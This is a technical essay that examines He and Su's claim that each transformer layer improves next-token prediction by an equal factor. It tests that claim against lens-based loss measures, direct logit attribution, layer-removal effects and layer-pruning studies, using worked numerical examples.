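In GPT-2 XL, Llama 3's instruct version, RWKV-Raven and Mamba, He and Su also used each hidden state to predict the index of the previous token, the current token and the token two places ahead. PR rose with depth for the previous and current tokens, and fell for the next token and the one after it. RWKV-Raven and Mamba don't use standard attention, so the pattern doesn't depend on it.

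They describe this as the models forgetting earlier information while getting better at predicting what comes next. The rise in PR shows only that a linear regression becomes worse at recovering the current token's index. The information could remain in the state in a form that the regression can't use. In GPT-2, nostalgebraist found traces of the input token in later layers.

PR falls for the token two places ahead even though training scores only the next token at each position. Predicting either token may help predict the other, since words often come in familiar sequences. Attention at later positions can also draw on the current state, so training can favor information there that helps predict later tokens.

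### Suggested uses

He and Su propose several ways to use the law, mostly as ideas for future work:

- **Efficiency.** Developers could look for depths and training data that minimise $\rho^{L-1}$, the share of first-layer PR that remains after all $L$ layers.
- **Training speed.** Different learning rates for different layers might help a model reach the pattern sooner.
- **Pruning and fine-tuning.** It may help to preserve the law when removing parts of a model or adapting it to a new task, for example with LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed.
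- **Transfer to new subjects.** The law could guide developers who keep the lower layers fixed and retrain the upper ones.
- **Interpretation.** Researchers could develop methods that explain a prediction through all the layers together, not just a few.

The first proposal would make a model better at predicting text only if a lower PR went with a lower cross-entropy loss. A developer could reduce PR by making the next token's index easier to recover with a linear regression, without improving the probabilities that the model assigns to tokens. The proposals for pruning and fine-tuning depend on the further assumption that following the law helps a model and isn't just a by-product of successful training.

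## Does the equal factor survive a change of measure?

The equal factor mostly does not survive a change of measure. The error falls with depth in every variation that He and Su tried, but by a nearly constant factor only with the vocabulary in its original order, a well-chosen text and an extra normalisation step. Much of the evidence comes from their supplementary checks, most of which cover four models: GPT-2 XL, the instruct version of Llama 3, RWKV-Raven and Mamba.

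### The order of the vocabulary

PR scores a prediction of the next token's index number. The indices are only labels, so renumbering the tokens at random leaves the model and its predictions unchanged. If PR measured next-token prediction in general, renumbering shouldn't affect it much. When He and Su renumbered the tokens, PR still fell with depth, but the straight line in log PR became unclear.

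They suggest that the original order isn't arbitrary, because it comes from byte-pair encoding, the usual method of building a vocabulary. A program starts with single characters or bytes as its tokens. It finds the most common pair of neighbouring tokens in a large sample of text, adds the pair to the vocabulary as a new token, and repeats this until the vocabulary reaches the planned size. If "t" and "h" are the most common pair, "th" becomes the first new token, and "the" may follow soon after. Common combinations therefore tend to have lower numbers than rare ones.

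The order only roughly follows frequency. "th" keeps its low number even though most of its occurrences end up inside "the" and other longer tokens. Tokenizers also differ in where they list single characters. GPT-2's tokenizer turns "Hello, world!" into the numbers 15496, 11, 995 and 0, while Llama 2's turns it into 15043, 29892, 3186 and 29991. The comma is near the start of GPT-2's list but near the end of Llama 2's, which has 32,000 tokens.

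PR may therefore partly track how common the next token is, rather than which token it is. Suppose half of the next tokens in a text are common and spread evenly over the numbers 0 to 1,000, and the other half are rarer and spread evenly from 10,000 to 50,000. If the hidden state could be used to determine only which half the next token belongs to, PR would be about 0.23. If it could also be used to determine exactly which common token came next, PR would fall by only about 0.00015 more, but the cross-entropy loss at those positions could fall by about 10 bits, from an even guess among a thousand tokens to certainty.

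In Llama 2, a state could also lower PR by indicating whether a punctuation mark comes next, because the comma and the exclamation mark are far from most common words in the list.

In a later version of their paper, He and Su acknowledge that the law appears with PR but not with the alternatives they tried. They hypothesise that the index order carries structural information that ordinary classification measures miss. They believe the law could extend beyond PR, but leave a more general form to future work. They also note that Cheng Shi, Liming Pan and Ivan Dokmanić used a similar measure, the error of the best linear fit, to study simpler networks. Those networks were learning to predict numbers, though, so a close answer was better than a distant one, which is not the case in next-token prediction.

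The reply is reasonable, but it narrows the law. If the even decline depends on structure in the index order, then the law describes an even improvement in predicting a token's place in that order.

Shuffling the whole vocabulary destroys frequency order and every other regularity at once, so it can't show whether the straight line depends on frequency in particular. A narrower test would shuffle tokens only among others of similar frequency. If the straight line remained, frequency would probably be enough to produce it. Otherwise, something else in the order must contribute.

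A single random shuffle is also a noisy test. A few very common tokens make up a large part of any text, so the result depends heavily on which numbers those tokens are assigned. Averaging the regression's squared error over many shuffles, and dividing it by the average variance, would remove this dependence. The resulting ratio would measure how well a linear regression can identify each token separately, with no credit for predicting a nearby number.

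### Separation fuzziness and normalisation

The law for image classifiers used separation fuzziness, which compares the variation within classes to the variation between them. He and Su applied this measure to language models by treating each possible next token as a class. Unlike PR, fuzziness doesn't depend on how the tokens are numbered. It still tended to fall with depth in the four models, but not by a clearly constant factor.

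They give two possible reasons. A vocabulary usually contains many more tokens than a hidden state has numbers (in GPT-2 XL, 50,257 tokens and 1,600 numbers), so there isn't room to separate all the classes independently. Similar or identical contexts can also have different continuations. If "She poured the" comes before "tea" in one document and "milk" in another, the model has the same hidden state in both places, and no layer can move it towards one class without moving it away from the other. In the image data, by contrast, each picture has one label.

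Both reasons explain why fuzziness may be a poor measure for language, and why its failure there isn't strong evidence against some other form of equal progress. But they also mean that the law for language models isn't simply the image law applied to new data, since He and Su had to change the measure to find it.

The normalisation check is less damaging. In pre-LN models, He and Su normalise each hidden state before fitting the regression, using the model's own type of normalisation without its learned scale and shift. When they left this step out, the law became noisier. Standardising the entries of each state worked as well as the model's own method.

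A linear regression can't remove differences in length between the states at different positions. Suppose that one position has the state (1, 3) and another has (10, 30). Standardisation turns both into (−1, 1), so the regression has to predict the same index for both. Without standardisation, the second state contributes ten times as much as the first to the regression's output. The regression can, however, undo any change that treats every position alike, and He and Su note that batch normalisation therefore makes no difference to PR.

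Normalising makes sense because each part of a pre-LN model also works on a normalised copy of the residual stream, so the regression's input is closer to what the next layer receives. But the law then describes the rescaled states, not the running sum itself.

### The choice of text

He and Su tested each model on eight text collections, and their main figure shows the strongest of the eight correlations for 19 of the 20 models. The exception is the chat version of Llama 2, for which C4 gave a very slightly stronger correlation than the collection shown. The other results are in their supplement, and some are considerably weaker.

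| Model | Strongest correlation | Weakest correlation | Average of all eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 | −0.997 (BookCorpus) | −0.884 (RedPajama) | −0.949 |
| GPT-2 XL | −0.994 (BookCorpus) | −0.957 (OSCAR) | −0.968 |
| Llama 1 13B | −0.994 (peS2o) | −0.956 (BookCorpus) | −0.987 |
| Llama 3 8B | −0.993 (BookCorpus) | −0.938 (peS2o) | −0.966 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 | −0.991 (C4) | −0.850 (BookCorpus) | −0.950 |
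| Mamba 2.8B | −0.997 (BookCorpus) | −0.966 (RedPajama) | −0.985 |

BookCorpus gives the strongest correlation for seven of the 20 models and the weakest for all six versions of Mistral 7B. No single standard text gives a close fit to the law for every model.

He and Su think the law is clearest on high-quality text that resembles a model's training data. It was clearest on peS2o for Llama 1 and 2 but on BookCorpus for Llama 3, which they take as a sign that better text is needed to reveal the law in models trained on better data. They also found that, on the same test text, GPT-2 models trained on C4 followed the law more closely than those trained on OSCAR, a web collection with fewer duplicates removed.

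Resemblance fits some of the results. GPT-1 was trained on BookCorpus and has its strongest correlation of the eight there. But Mamba was trained on the Pile, and its correlation there is −0.981, weaker than the −0.997 on BookCorpus. "Quality" is also hard to test if the main sign of a suitable text is that the law appears on it. He and Su would have a stronger case if they had chosen the text for each model by a fixed rule before calculating PR.

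In a further test, GPT-1 had correlations of −0.990 on medical textbooks, −0.995 on legal text and −0.998 on speeches from the US Congress, so a strong correlation isn't limited to text like the novels in its training data. The same model's correlation of only −0.884 on RedPajama, a broad mixture of text, is harder to explain.

### How much a high correlation can hide

Two simple calculations, neither from He and Su, show that a strong correlation is little evidence that PR falls by an equal factor at each layer. The first is for GPT-1, whose PR falls so little that equal factors and equal amounts give almost the same curve. If its PR fell by equal amounts, the correlation between layer number and log PR would still be stronger than −0.9999, which is closer to a perfect line than any measured value.

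The second calculation uses a line that is plainly curved. Between 0 and 1, the correlation between $x$ and $x^2$ is

$$\sqrt{\tfrac{15}{16}} \approx 0.97$$

If progress in log PR followed $x^2$ over the 11 steps of a 12-layer model, the first step would make less than 1% of the total progress and the last about 17%, or 21 times as much. Learning would be far from equal across the steps, but the correlation would still be about −0.96.

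Of the 160 correlations in He and Su's supplement, 76 are weaker than −0.968, the more exact value for this curve. So in nearly half of the combinations of model and text, the correlation alone can't rule out very unequal layers. Those models don't necessarily follow a squared curve, because random scatter around a straight line can weaken a correlation by the same amount.

The lack of a separate test set for the regression turns out to matter less. With $n$ positions and $d$ numbers in each hidden state, states made of pure noise would score about $1 - d/n$ instead of 1. For a state that does contain information, the same overfitting multiplies the score roughly as follows:

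$$\mathrm{PR}_{\text{measured}} \approx \mathrm{PR}_{\text{true}} \times \left(1 - \frac{d}{n}\right)$$

Because $d$ and $n$ are the same at every layer, the extra factor cancels when one layer's PR is divided by the previous layer's. Measuring PR on new text would therefore change its level much more than the ratios between layers. The cancellation is only approximate, because tokens from the same document aren't independent and the errors may vary more at some positions than at others. A separate test set would be worthwhile, but the lack of one is unlikely to have produced the straight line.

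### Loss and KL divergence

The lenses allow a more direct test because they give probabilities over real tokens. One could test whether each layer reduces the loss by the same factor, or whether each layer reduces perplexity by the same factor, which would mean subtracting the same amount from the loss.

The perplexity version is the closer match to He and Su's law. When two quantities are jointly normal, the information one gives about the other is $-\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2 \mathrm{PR}$ bits, so equal factors in PR would mean that each layer adds the same number of bits. Token indices are far from normally distributed, so this is only a loose guide. By this formula, GPT-1's total fall in PR after the first layer would correspond to about 0.06 bits, far less than the several bits of uncertainty in an ordinary next-token prediction.

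KL divergence from the final output can't fall by exactly the same factor at every layer. It is zero at the last layer by definition, and multiplying a positive number by a positive factor never gives zero. A test of the equal-factor law would have to leave out the last step or treat the law as an approximation that holds only before it.

Brothers, Tien and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering Uncertainty in Transformer Inference*, used the logit lens to measure the loss after each of GPT-2 XL's 48 layers on 330 English idioms with the last word missing. At almost every layer, the median update reduced the loss on the correct word, whether or not the model eventually got the word right. This agrees with He and Su, who also tested GPT-2 XL, about the direction of change, but the loss can fall at almost every layer and still do so in very unequal steps.

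The results from Brothers and colleagues also suggest why an average may not follow a constant factor even if individual predictions do. They separately measured the loss against the word the model ranked first. At the last layer, this loss averaged 0.43 when the model was right and 1.91 when it was wrong, so some predictions end up much more settled than others. Suppose two tokens both start with a loss of 8 bits, and one token's loss halves at each layer while the other's falls by 10%.

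| After layer | First token (bits) | Second token (bits) | Average (bits) | Average as a fraction of the previous one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 8 | 8 | – |
| 2 | 4 | 7.2 | 5.6 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 2 | 6.5 | 4.2 | 0.76 |
| 4 | 1 | 5.8 | 3.4 | 0.81 |

Each token's loss shrinks by its own constant factor, but the average loss shrinks by a smaller and smaller proportion, because the slower token makes up a growing share of what remains. Unless all tokens improved at the same rate, a constant factor in pooled data would therefore need a separate explanation.

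Belrose and colleagues report that perplexity under the tuned lens tends to fall with each successive layer. They publish the results as curves, which show the decline but don't give precise layer-to-layer ratios. Lombardo and colleagues' comparison showed that the shape of the curve also depends on the lens, so a factor that is constant under a trained lens would be unlikely to remain constant under the logit lens.

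*From Words to Amino Acids* (2026) gives the clearest description of unequal steps. It applies both lenses to four families of models that treat a protein as a sequence of amino acids, and measures each layer's KL divergence from the final output. In most of them, the divergence stayed level or fell slightly through the early layers, then fell more clearly in the later ones. The decline in ESM2 was closer to steady.

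A level stretch followed by a steeper fall fits neither version of the law. For example, losses of 8, 7.5, 6 and 2 bits have successive ratios of 0.94, 0.80 and 0.33, and the drops grow from 0.5 to 1.5 to 4 bits. Applying this evidence to language requires caution, because there are just 20 standard amino acids, compared with tens of thousands of tokens in a language model's vocabulary, and because the early layers of the protein models often already agreed fairly well with the final prediction.

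*Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (2025) shows roughly how much the steps vary in language models. It treats the logit lens's reading at each layer of 50 models as the output of a separate model, then calculates the KL divergence between neighbouring layers. The median was 3.0 bits per byte of text, with a standard deviation of 13. The median divergence was 2.2 between models of different types and 0.40 between a model and its fine-tuned version.

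A spread this wide doesn't look like equal steps, though part of it comes from differences between models. Models of the same type had similar profiles from layer to layer, so the variation isn't just noise. Divergence between neighbouring layers measures how far the reading moves, whether or not it moves towards the right answer. A layer that changed only the coordinates could produce a large value without changing what the model had computed.

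These results count against reading the law as a general claim that every layer improves next-token prediction equally, but they don't refute it as a claim about PR. A direct comparison would calculate PR, loss and KL divergence from the same hidden states on the same text, and the toolkit from Razzhigaev and colleagues could already supply the losses.

### Has anyone repeated the result?

As of October 2026, no one seems to have published an independent replication of the law, although a small one inside a paper on another subject would be easy to miss. No one seems to have tested PR on open-weight models released in 2025 or 2026 either. It is therefore unknown whether the pattern holds in models much larger than those He and Su tested, or in designs that no longer add each layer's output to a single running sum.

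The work needed is modest. He and Su have published their code, and for most of the text collections they used only 100 documents.

*Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues, 2026) compares models of different depths instead of successive layers within one model. It finds that the part of the loss that depends on depth is inversely proportional to the number of layers, so doubling the depth halves it. A fixed factor per layer would reduce the loss much faster. If 20 layers left 10% of some error, 40 layers would leave 1% with a fixed factor per layer and 5% with inverse scaling.

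The two findings are compatible, because He and Su found that the factor moves closer to 1 in larger models. PR could fall by the same factor at each layer within a model, while the benefit of adding layers shrinks from one model to the next. But the inverse relationship doesn't replicate their result, because it concerns only the loss after the final layer.

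## How much does each layer contribute to the final prediction?

Researchers measure a layer's contribution in four main ways. They compare the decoded loss before and after the layer, calculate what its output adds directly to a token's logit, measure how far its output moves the hidden state, or skip the layer and measure how the final prediction changes. These methods measure different quantities, so a layer can greatly improve the decoded prediction even though skipping it does little harm to the final one.

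### Four measures

Let $\mathcal{L}(h_l)$ be the loss that a lens gives for the hidden state after $l$ layers. The gain from the next layer is

$$g_l = \mathcal{L}(h_l) - \mathcal{L}(h_{l+1})$$

The layers' gains add up to the total fall in loss, $\mathcal{L}(h_0) - \mathcal{L}(h_L)$, because each intermediate loss is added once and subtracted once. Each gain depends on the lens, however, so the whole gain from an answer can be attributed to a layer that only made an earlier layer's answer readable through the lens.

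The direct contribution is the part of a token's final logit that comes straight from one layer's output. Calculating it is known as direct logit attribution. In a model that ends with RMSNorm, the direct contribution to token $t$ is

$$d_l(t) = \frac{\langle F_l(h_l),\; \gamma \odot u_t \rangle}{\rho}$$

Here $u_t$ is the token's row of the unembedding matrix, $\gamma$ is the learned scale of the final normalisation, and $\rho$ is the root-mean-square size of the entries in the final hidden state. $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication, and the angle brackets mean a dot product. The direct contributions of the embedding and all the layers add up to the logit.

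The size and angle of an update compare the layer's output with the state it is added to:

$$s_l = \frac{\|F_l(h_l)\|}{\|h_l\|}, \qquad c_l = \cos\big(F_l(h_l),\, h_l\big)$$

A positive cosine means that the layer strengthens what is already in the residual stream, a negative cosine means that it removes some of what is there, and a cosine of zero means that its update is orthogonal to the stream. Neither formula includes a token, so a large update may improve the prediction, worsen it or leave it unchanged.

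The removal effect compares the model with and without the layer:

$$r_l(t) = z_t - z_t^{\setminus l}$$

where $z_t$ is the token's final logit in the full model, and $z_t^{\setminus l}$ is its logit when the layer is skipped and every later layer works on the altered state. Many researchers use the change in loss or probability instead of the change in logit.

### An example in which the measures disagree

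Suppose a correct token and its only competitor both start with a logit of 0. Layer A adds 3 to the correct token's logit. Layer B adds −2, but only because it corrects A. Layer C adds 1 regardless of what the other layers add. The correct token's final logit is 2.

Removing layer A leaves layer B with nothing to correct, so B adds 0 and the final logit is 1. A's removal effect is therefore only 1, although its direct contribution is 3. The table lists all the measures, assuming that the layers write nothing else and that there is no normalisation.

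| Layer | Direct contribution | Size of update | Gain in loss (bits) | Removal effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 3 | 0.93 | 1 |
| B | −2 | 2 | −0.38 | −2 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 0.27 | 1 |
| Sum | 2 | 6 | 0.82 | 0 |

A's direct contribution is three times C's, but removing either one has an equally large effect. B corrects A, so it looks harmful on this text, where A raised the right token, but it would help on a text where A raised the wrong one.

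The removal effects add up to 0, even though the three layers together raise the logit by 2. Pairs of layers can show the same mismatch. Skipping A and B together lowers the logit by 1, but their separate effects add up to −1, which would suggest a rise. So we can't predict the effect of removing a whole block of layers from a test that skips one layer at a time.

Averaging each layer's effect over every order in which the layers could be added to the model would make the effects add up. This average, called the Shapley value in game theory, is 2 for A, −1 for B and 1 for C. Computing it requires running the model with every subset of its layers, which takes eight runs here but about $10^{24}$ for a model with 80 layers. Most of the subsets would also leave the model too damaged to be informative.

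### Direct contributions and the final normalisation

The formula for the direct contribution treats $\rho$ as a fixed number, but every layer affects it. Suppose the final normalisation divides the state by its length and multiplies it by 10. Before the last layer, the state has length 3 and points exactly in the correct token's direction, so the token's logit would be 10. The last layer then adds a vector of length 4 at right angles to that direction. The state's length becomes 5, and the logit falls to 10 × 3/5 = 6.

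The last layer's direct contribution is 0, yet the logit would be 4 higher without it. The attribution credits the earlier layers with 6 and doesn't show that the last layer lowers the logit by 4. The contributions add up to the logit for that one run, but they can't be used to predict what would happen if a layer were missing.

Only the differences between logits affect the prediction, so a layer that raises every logit equally makes a direct contribution to the correct token but leaves the prediction unchanged. Oskin avoids this in *Through the Looking Glass* by subtracting the average row of the unembedding matrix from $u_t$, so that a contribution counts only if it favours the token over the average one.

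*LM Transparency Tool* (Tufanov, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2024) presents a program that shows which tokens a hidden state or a single component's update promotes, and lets the user choose whether to apply the final normalisation to the state first. This choice can change which token ranks first because normalisation multiplies the state by the learned scale $\gamma$, though dividing by $\rho$ alone can't change it.

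Direct contributions also largely cancel. Oskin calculated them for single MLP neurons and single channels of attention heads in 18 models. The contributions that pushed away from the predicted token added up to a median of seven times the net contribution towards it. A component's share therefore depends heavily on whether one divides its contribution by the net or by the sum of absolute values. In the example with A, B and C, layer A supplies 150% of the net and 50% of the sum of absolute values.

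A single prediction in Oskin's models appears to rest on between 3,000 and 200,000 components when contributions are divided by the total, but only on dozens when they are divided by the net. In his main 12-layer model, 53 components carried 90% of a prediction. Eight were enough to produce the same token when he set all the other components at that position to zero, while eight random components failed to do so in all 115 attempts. This supports dividing by the net, at least if the aim is to find the components a prediction needs.

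### Adding the indirect effects

An early layer can affect the output by changing what later layers do, but its direct contribution doesn't include this indirect effect. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (Jantsch, Koh and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual remedy, activation patching, which overwrites a component's output and reruns the rest of the model. This measures direct and indirect effects together, but it needs a separate run for every component.

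Their own method starts with the unembedding vector of the target token and carries it backwards through the layers. At each attention part and MLP, it adds a term for how that component would respond to a change in its input. The result at any depth is an "effective target", and a component's score is the dot product of its output with the effective target just above it. One forward pass and one backward pass are enough to score every component.

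In the example, suppose B always subtracts two-thirds of whatever A writes. The target then shrinks from 1 to 1/3 by the time it reaches A, so A's score is 3 × 1/3 = 1. This equals the effect of removing A, but we can calculate it without removing A.

The agreement is exact only because B responds in proportion to A. In a real model, the method replaces attention and MLPs with linear approximations based on their behavior on that text, so it would not detect a layer that becomes active only when another is missing. The approximation for attention also means the scores may not add up to the logit.

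Jantsch and colleagues tested the method on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by using it to rank the input tokens. In one test, they blanked out the top-ranked tokens, which should lower the probability of the correct answer. In the other, they kept only those tokens, which should preserve it. Their method had the best combined score on all three datasets. It scored 28.1 against 19.6 for the runner-up on factual sentences, but only 74.8 against 72.4 on reading comprehension. In the blanking test alone, simple methods based on attention weights did slightly better on those two datasets.

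That is evidence about input tokens. The method can also score attention heads and neurons, but scoring a whole layer would take another step, such as adding up the scores of its parts.

### How much layers change the hidden state

*Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) gives the most detailed measurements of update size. It mainly covers Llama 3.1 70B, using ten grade-school maths problems from the GSM8K dataset. The size of an update relative to the residual stream was fairly constant through the first half of the layers, dropped sharply near the middle, most steeply for attention, and rose again only in the last few layers.

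The angle changed at about the same depth. After a few early layers, the cosine was mostly negative through the first half, so these layers tended to remove some of what the residual stream held. In the second half it turned positive. Csordás and colleagues interpret this as a switch from computing features to strengthening existing ones. They note, however, that the cosine can't detect new features if a layer erases or strengthens old ones at the same time.

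Qwen 3 32B didn't follow this pattern. Its later layers kept changing the state and mattered more than the early ones. The relative updates also stayed steadier in the smaller Qwen 3 models than in Llama.

A negative cosine between a layer's output and the whole residual stream doesn't show which earlier output the layer is removing. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared the outputs of individual layers with one another in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, averaging over about 100,000 tokens of Wikipedia text. In five of seven model families (Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2), neighbouring layers tended to write in opposing directions, with a typical cosine of around −0.2 and a minimum of −0.4. This opposition was clearest in the first two-thirds of the layers. Layers further apart didn't oppose each other on average.

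A cosine of −0.2 is a modest amount of opposition. If two layers write vectors of the same length, the second cancels a fifth of what the first wrote, and most of what it writes points in other directions. But two random vectors with 4,096 entries, the width of Llama 3.1 8B, would almost never have a cosine as low as −0.1.

The cosine alone doesn't prove that the second layer responds to the first, because both might be responding to something else in the text. So Patrawala and colleagues scaled a layer's output up or down before the next layer received it, and the next layer's opposition rose and fell almost in proportion. They also used the next layer's derivatives to approximate its response, which varied by direction. Along some of the directions in which the first layer wrote most strongly, the next layer cancelled the output almost entirely, and along others it increased the output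 by about half.

They suggest that one layer writes several candidate features and the next deletes the wrong ones. For example, at the last part of the number "1,808,202", one layer might write "hundred", "thousand" and "million", and the next might use the context to delete the first two. They don't test this idea, but it fits their finding that, in a long text, the number of corrections per token rises by roughly one for every 1,000 tokens of context.

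GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models showed no such correction. Patrawala and colleagues suspect the cause is dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. Both designs apply it after the attention parts and MLPs. The correction also depends on how far training has progressed, since OLMo 7B didn't show it after 5% of its training but had begun to by 21%. Much of the early work on lenses and direct contributions used GPT-2, so the gap between direct contributions and removal effects may be wider in newer models than that work suggests.

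### Skipping one layer

Csordás and colleagues also measured the effects of removing layers from Llama 3.1 70B. They skipped one layer at a time and recorded how much the final probabilities changed and how much each later layer's output changed relative to its size.

Skipping a layer in the first half changed what many later layers wrote, but skipping one in the second half had little effect on the layers above it, so the late layers don't depend much on each other. They are still about as important for the output as the early layers, as shown by a graph in the appendix that includes the token being predicted at each position. The paper's abstract, however, says that skipping the late layers has a much smaller effect on output predictions.

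The abstract's claim holds for later tokens. In a second version of the test, the researchers skipped a layer only up to a certain position and measured the effect on predictions after that position. Skipping layers in the second half had very little effect on these predictions, apart from a few layers near the top. So in this model, the first half prepares information that later positions will use, while the second half mostly adjusts the prediction at the current position.

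The layers' nearly equal effects on current predictions may partly reflect how the effects were measured. Csordás and colleagues report the largest effect found at any position in any of the ten problems, because a layer might do something important only occasionally. They measure the effect as the distance between two lists of probabilities, and this distance can't exceed $\sqrt{2}$. A layer will score near this maximum if skipping it completely changes the prediction at just one position. If this is true of almost all the layers, their scores will be nearly equal, even though an average over positions could show larger differences.

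### Pruning many layers

Pruning studies remove whole blocks of layers to make models smaller. The best-known early result is from Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*. To choose which $n$ layers to remove, they calculated the angle between the state entering a block and the state leaving it:

$$d(h_l, h_{l+n}) = \frac{1}{\pi} \arccos\left(\frac{h_l \cdot h_{l+n}}{\|h_l\|\,\|h_{l+n}\|}\right)$$

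This distance is 0 if the two states point the same way and 0.5 if they are at right angles. The researchers removed the block with the smallest distance and connected the layers on either side. Then they usually "healed" the model by fine-tuning it on 164 or 328 million tokens of web text.

In tests on models released in 2023, with 2.7 to 70 billion parameters and 32 to 80 layers, removing more layers barely changed accuracy on the multiple-choice exam MMLU at first. Past a certain point, accuracy fell abruptly to the level of random guessing.

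| Models | Share of layers removed before MMLU collapsed |
|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 45–55% |
| Mistral 7B | 35% |
| Phi-2 | 25% |
| Qwen | 20% |

The blocks with the smallest distance were usually deep in the stack, but blocks that included the final layer had some of the largest distances. Gromov and colleagues advise against ever removing that layer.

*ShortGPT* (Men, Xu and colleagues, 2024) reaches a similar conclusion with a similar method. It scores each layer by how closely the layer's output resembles its input, removes the layers that change the state least, and reports better results than earlier, more complicated pruning methods. Both papers use the size of a layer's update to predict the effect of removing it, and their success shows that the two are related, at least on the benchmarks they used.

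But it doesn't show that half of Llama 2's layers did nothing, because MMLU accuracy depends only on which of the four answers ranks first. If the probability of the correct letter falls from 0.9 to 0.4 while the other three rise to 0.2 each, the answer is still right, but the loss rises from 0.15 to 1.32 bits. Gromov and colleagues found that the next-token loss of the healed models grew slowly and steadily with every layer removed, even where MMLU accuracy was flat.

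Healing also changes what the test measures. Without healing, removing even a few of the deepest layers of Llama 2 70B, while keeping the last one, lowered accuracy and sharply raised the loss. With healing, this crude method did nearly as well as choosing the block of layers by angle. The remaining layers could be trained to work without the deep ones, but the original model had depended on them.

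The choice of test can change which layers look redundant. *Does the VGGT Family Need All Its Layers?* (2026), a study of vision models, reports in its survey of earlier work that Kim and colleagues found different patterns of redundancy in Llama and Qwen models depending on the objective they used to score the layers. If so, a layer's redundancy depends on the task as well as the model.

### Effective depth

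Some researchers summarise these profiles in one number, the effective depth, which is meant to mark where a model stops building new features and starts refining its prediction. Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, calculated it for 12 models based on Qwen2.5, using three definitions:

- the layer where the average cosine between updates and the residual stream turns from negative to positive
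- the layer where the logit lens's KL divergence from the final output falls below half of its highest value
- the layer where the logit lens's top five tokens first overlap with the final top five by more than 0.3.

The table gives effective depth as a share of all layers for the instruct models on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense sentence completion.

| Model | Layers | By cosine | By KL divergence | By top-five overlap |
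|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 28 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 28 | 0.64 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 48 | 0.58 | 0.85 | 0.96 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 64 | 0.69 | 0.95 | 0.97 |

Hu and colleagues conclude that models of all sizes leave a similar share of their depth underused. That share is around a third or more by the cosine definition but often less than a tenth by the other two, so it depends much more on the definition than on the size of the model. They acknowledge that the definitions based on the logit lens can be unstable. For one 1.5-billion-parameter model, the effective depth by the KL definition is layer 20 on HellaSwag and layer 1 on GSM8K.

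"Effective" is also a strange word for the depth that the KL definition measures. In the 32-billion-parameter model, the divergence falls below half of its peak only about three layers from the end, so the last few layers have to remove the rest, possibly close to half of the peak. These layers lie beyond the model's effective depth, yet they may be among its most productive when measured by how much they reduce the divergence.

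### Why a layer that is cheap to remove may still do work

When a layer is removed, later layers may compensate for it, which researchers call self-repair. Patrawala and colleagues cite several studies that observed this after removing attention components. Suppose layer D adds 2 to the correct token's logit, and a later layer E adds 2 only if D hasn't. Skipping only D leaves the logit unchanged because E adds the 2 instead, and skipping only E leaves it unchanged because E was adding nothing. Skipping both lowers the logit by 2. So even though removing either layer alone has no effect, D still contributed to the full model's prediction, and pruning both layers may not be safe.

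Patrawala and colleagues saw something similar when they removed a layer's output entirely from the next layer's input. The next layer wrote partly in the same direction as the missing output, restoring some of it, instead of opposing it. The effect was strongest in early layers. It may have the same cause as the ordinary corrections or a separate one, and removing a layer's output puts the model in a state that never occurs in normal use.

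A layer may also affect predictions at later positions, because attention there can read what the layer wrote at earlier ones. Measuring only the current prediction misses this effect, so early layers with small direct contributions shouldn't be dismissed. The deep layers in Llama 3.1 70B seem to contribute little this way, since later predictions barely changed when Csordás and colleagues skipped them.

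Oskin argues that the many components outside the small set responsible for a prediction don't store information for later tokens either. Keeping only that set at one position damaged that position's prediction a quarter as much as keeping a random set of the same size. The damage at each of the next 512 tokens was the same in both cases. But this comparison alone shows only that the chosen set is no more useful to later tokens than a random one. He removed nearly all the components in both cases, so both could be losing the same useful information.

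About three-quarters of what a layer adds to the residual stream is a fixed linear function of the state it receives, whatever the model is about to predict. His other explanation for what the rest of the model does is that this part keeps the stream organised so that many components can share it. Such upkeep would contribute little to the prediction directly, but removing it could do a lot of damage.

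Removing any number of layers from Llama 2 70B lowered its scores on GSM8K and HellaSwag, but its MMLU score was unaffected until nearly half the layers were gone. Gromov and colleagues suggest that the deep layers matter more for reasoning than for storing knowledge.

A simpler explanation for the GSM8K result is that small errors build up over a long answer. A model that gets each step right 99.9% of the time will get 100 steps in a row right about 90% of the time, but at 99% per step this falls to 37%. To test whether long answers were the problem, Gromov and colleagues had the pruned models write out their reasoning on MMLU before answering. Accuracy again stayed level, which counts against the explanation. However, the test wasn't very sensitive, because even the unpruned model scored only about 43% this way, compared with 69% when it answered directly and 25% for guessing.

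HellaSwag doesn't fit either explanation neatly, because it needs no long written answer and choosing a sensible ending to an everyday story isn't much like solving a maths problem. But it is usually scored by comparing the probabilities a model gives to whole endings, so small changes in next-token probabilities can alter the result. The deep layers may matter wherever a task depends on fairly exact probabilities, whether or not it involves reasoning.

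Finally, a layer may matter a great deal on very few tokens. If it lowers the loss by 5 bits on one token in a thousand and has no effect on the rest, removing it raises the average loss by only 0.005 bits.

### Do all layers matter equally?

The gain in decoded loss is the most directly relevant of the four measures to He and Su's law, because the law concerns how much PR improves from one layer to the next.

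Removal effects instead show which layers a trained model can do without, and layers with equal gains can have unequal removal effects. Suppose three layers each add 1 to the correct token's logit, but the second and third do it by copying what the first wrote. Each layer's direct contribution is 1, and the decoded logit also rises by 1 at each layer. Skipping either the second or the third layer lowers the final logit by 1, but skipping the first lowers it by 3 because the other two then have nothing to copy.

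So the pruning results don't refute the law of equi-learning, which gives no reason to expect that removing any layer would harm predictions equally. The size of a layer's update is weaker evidence on either question, because the next layer can partly reverse a large change.

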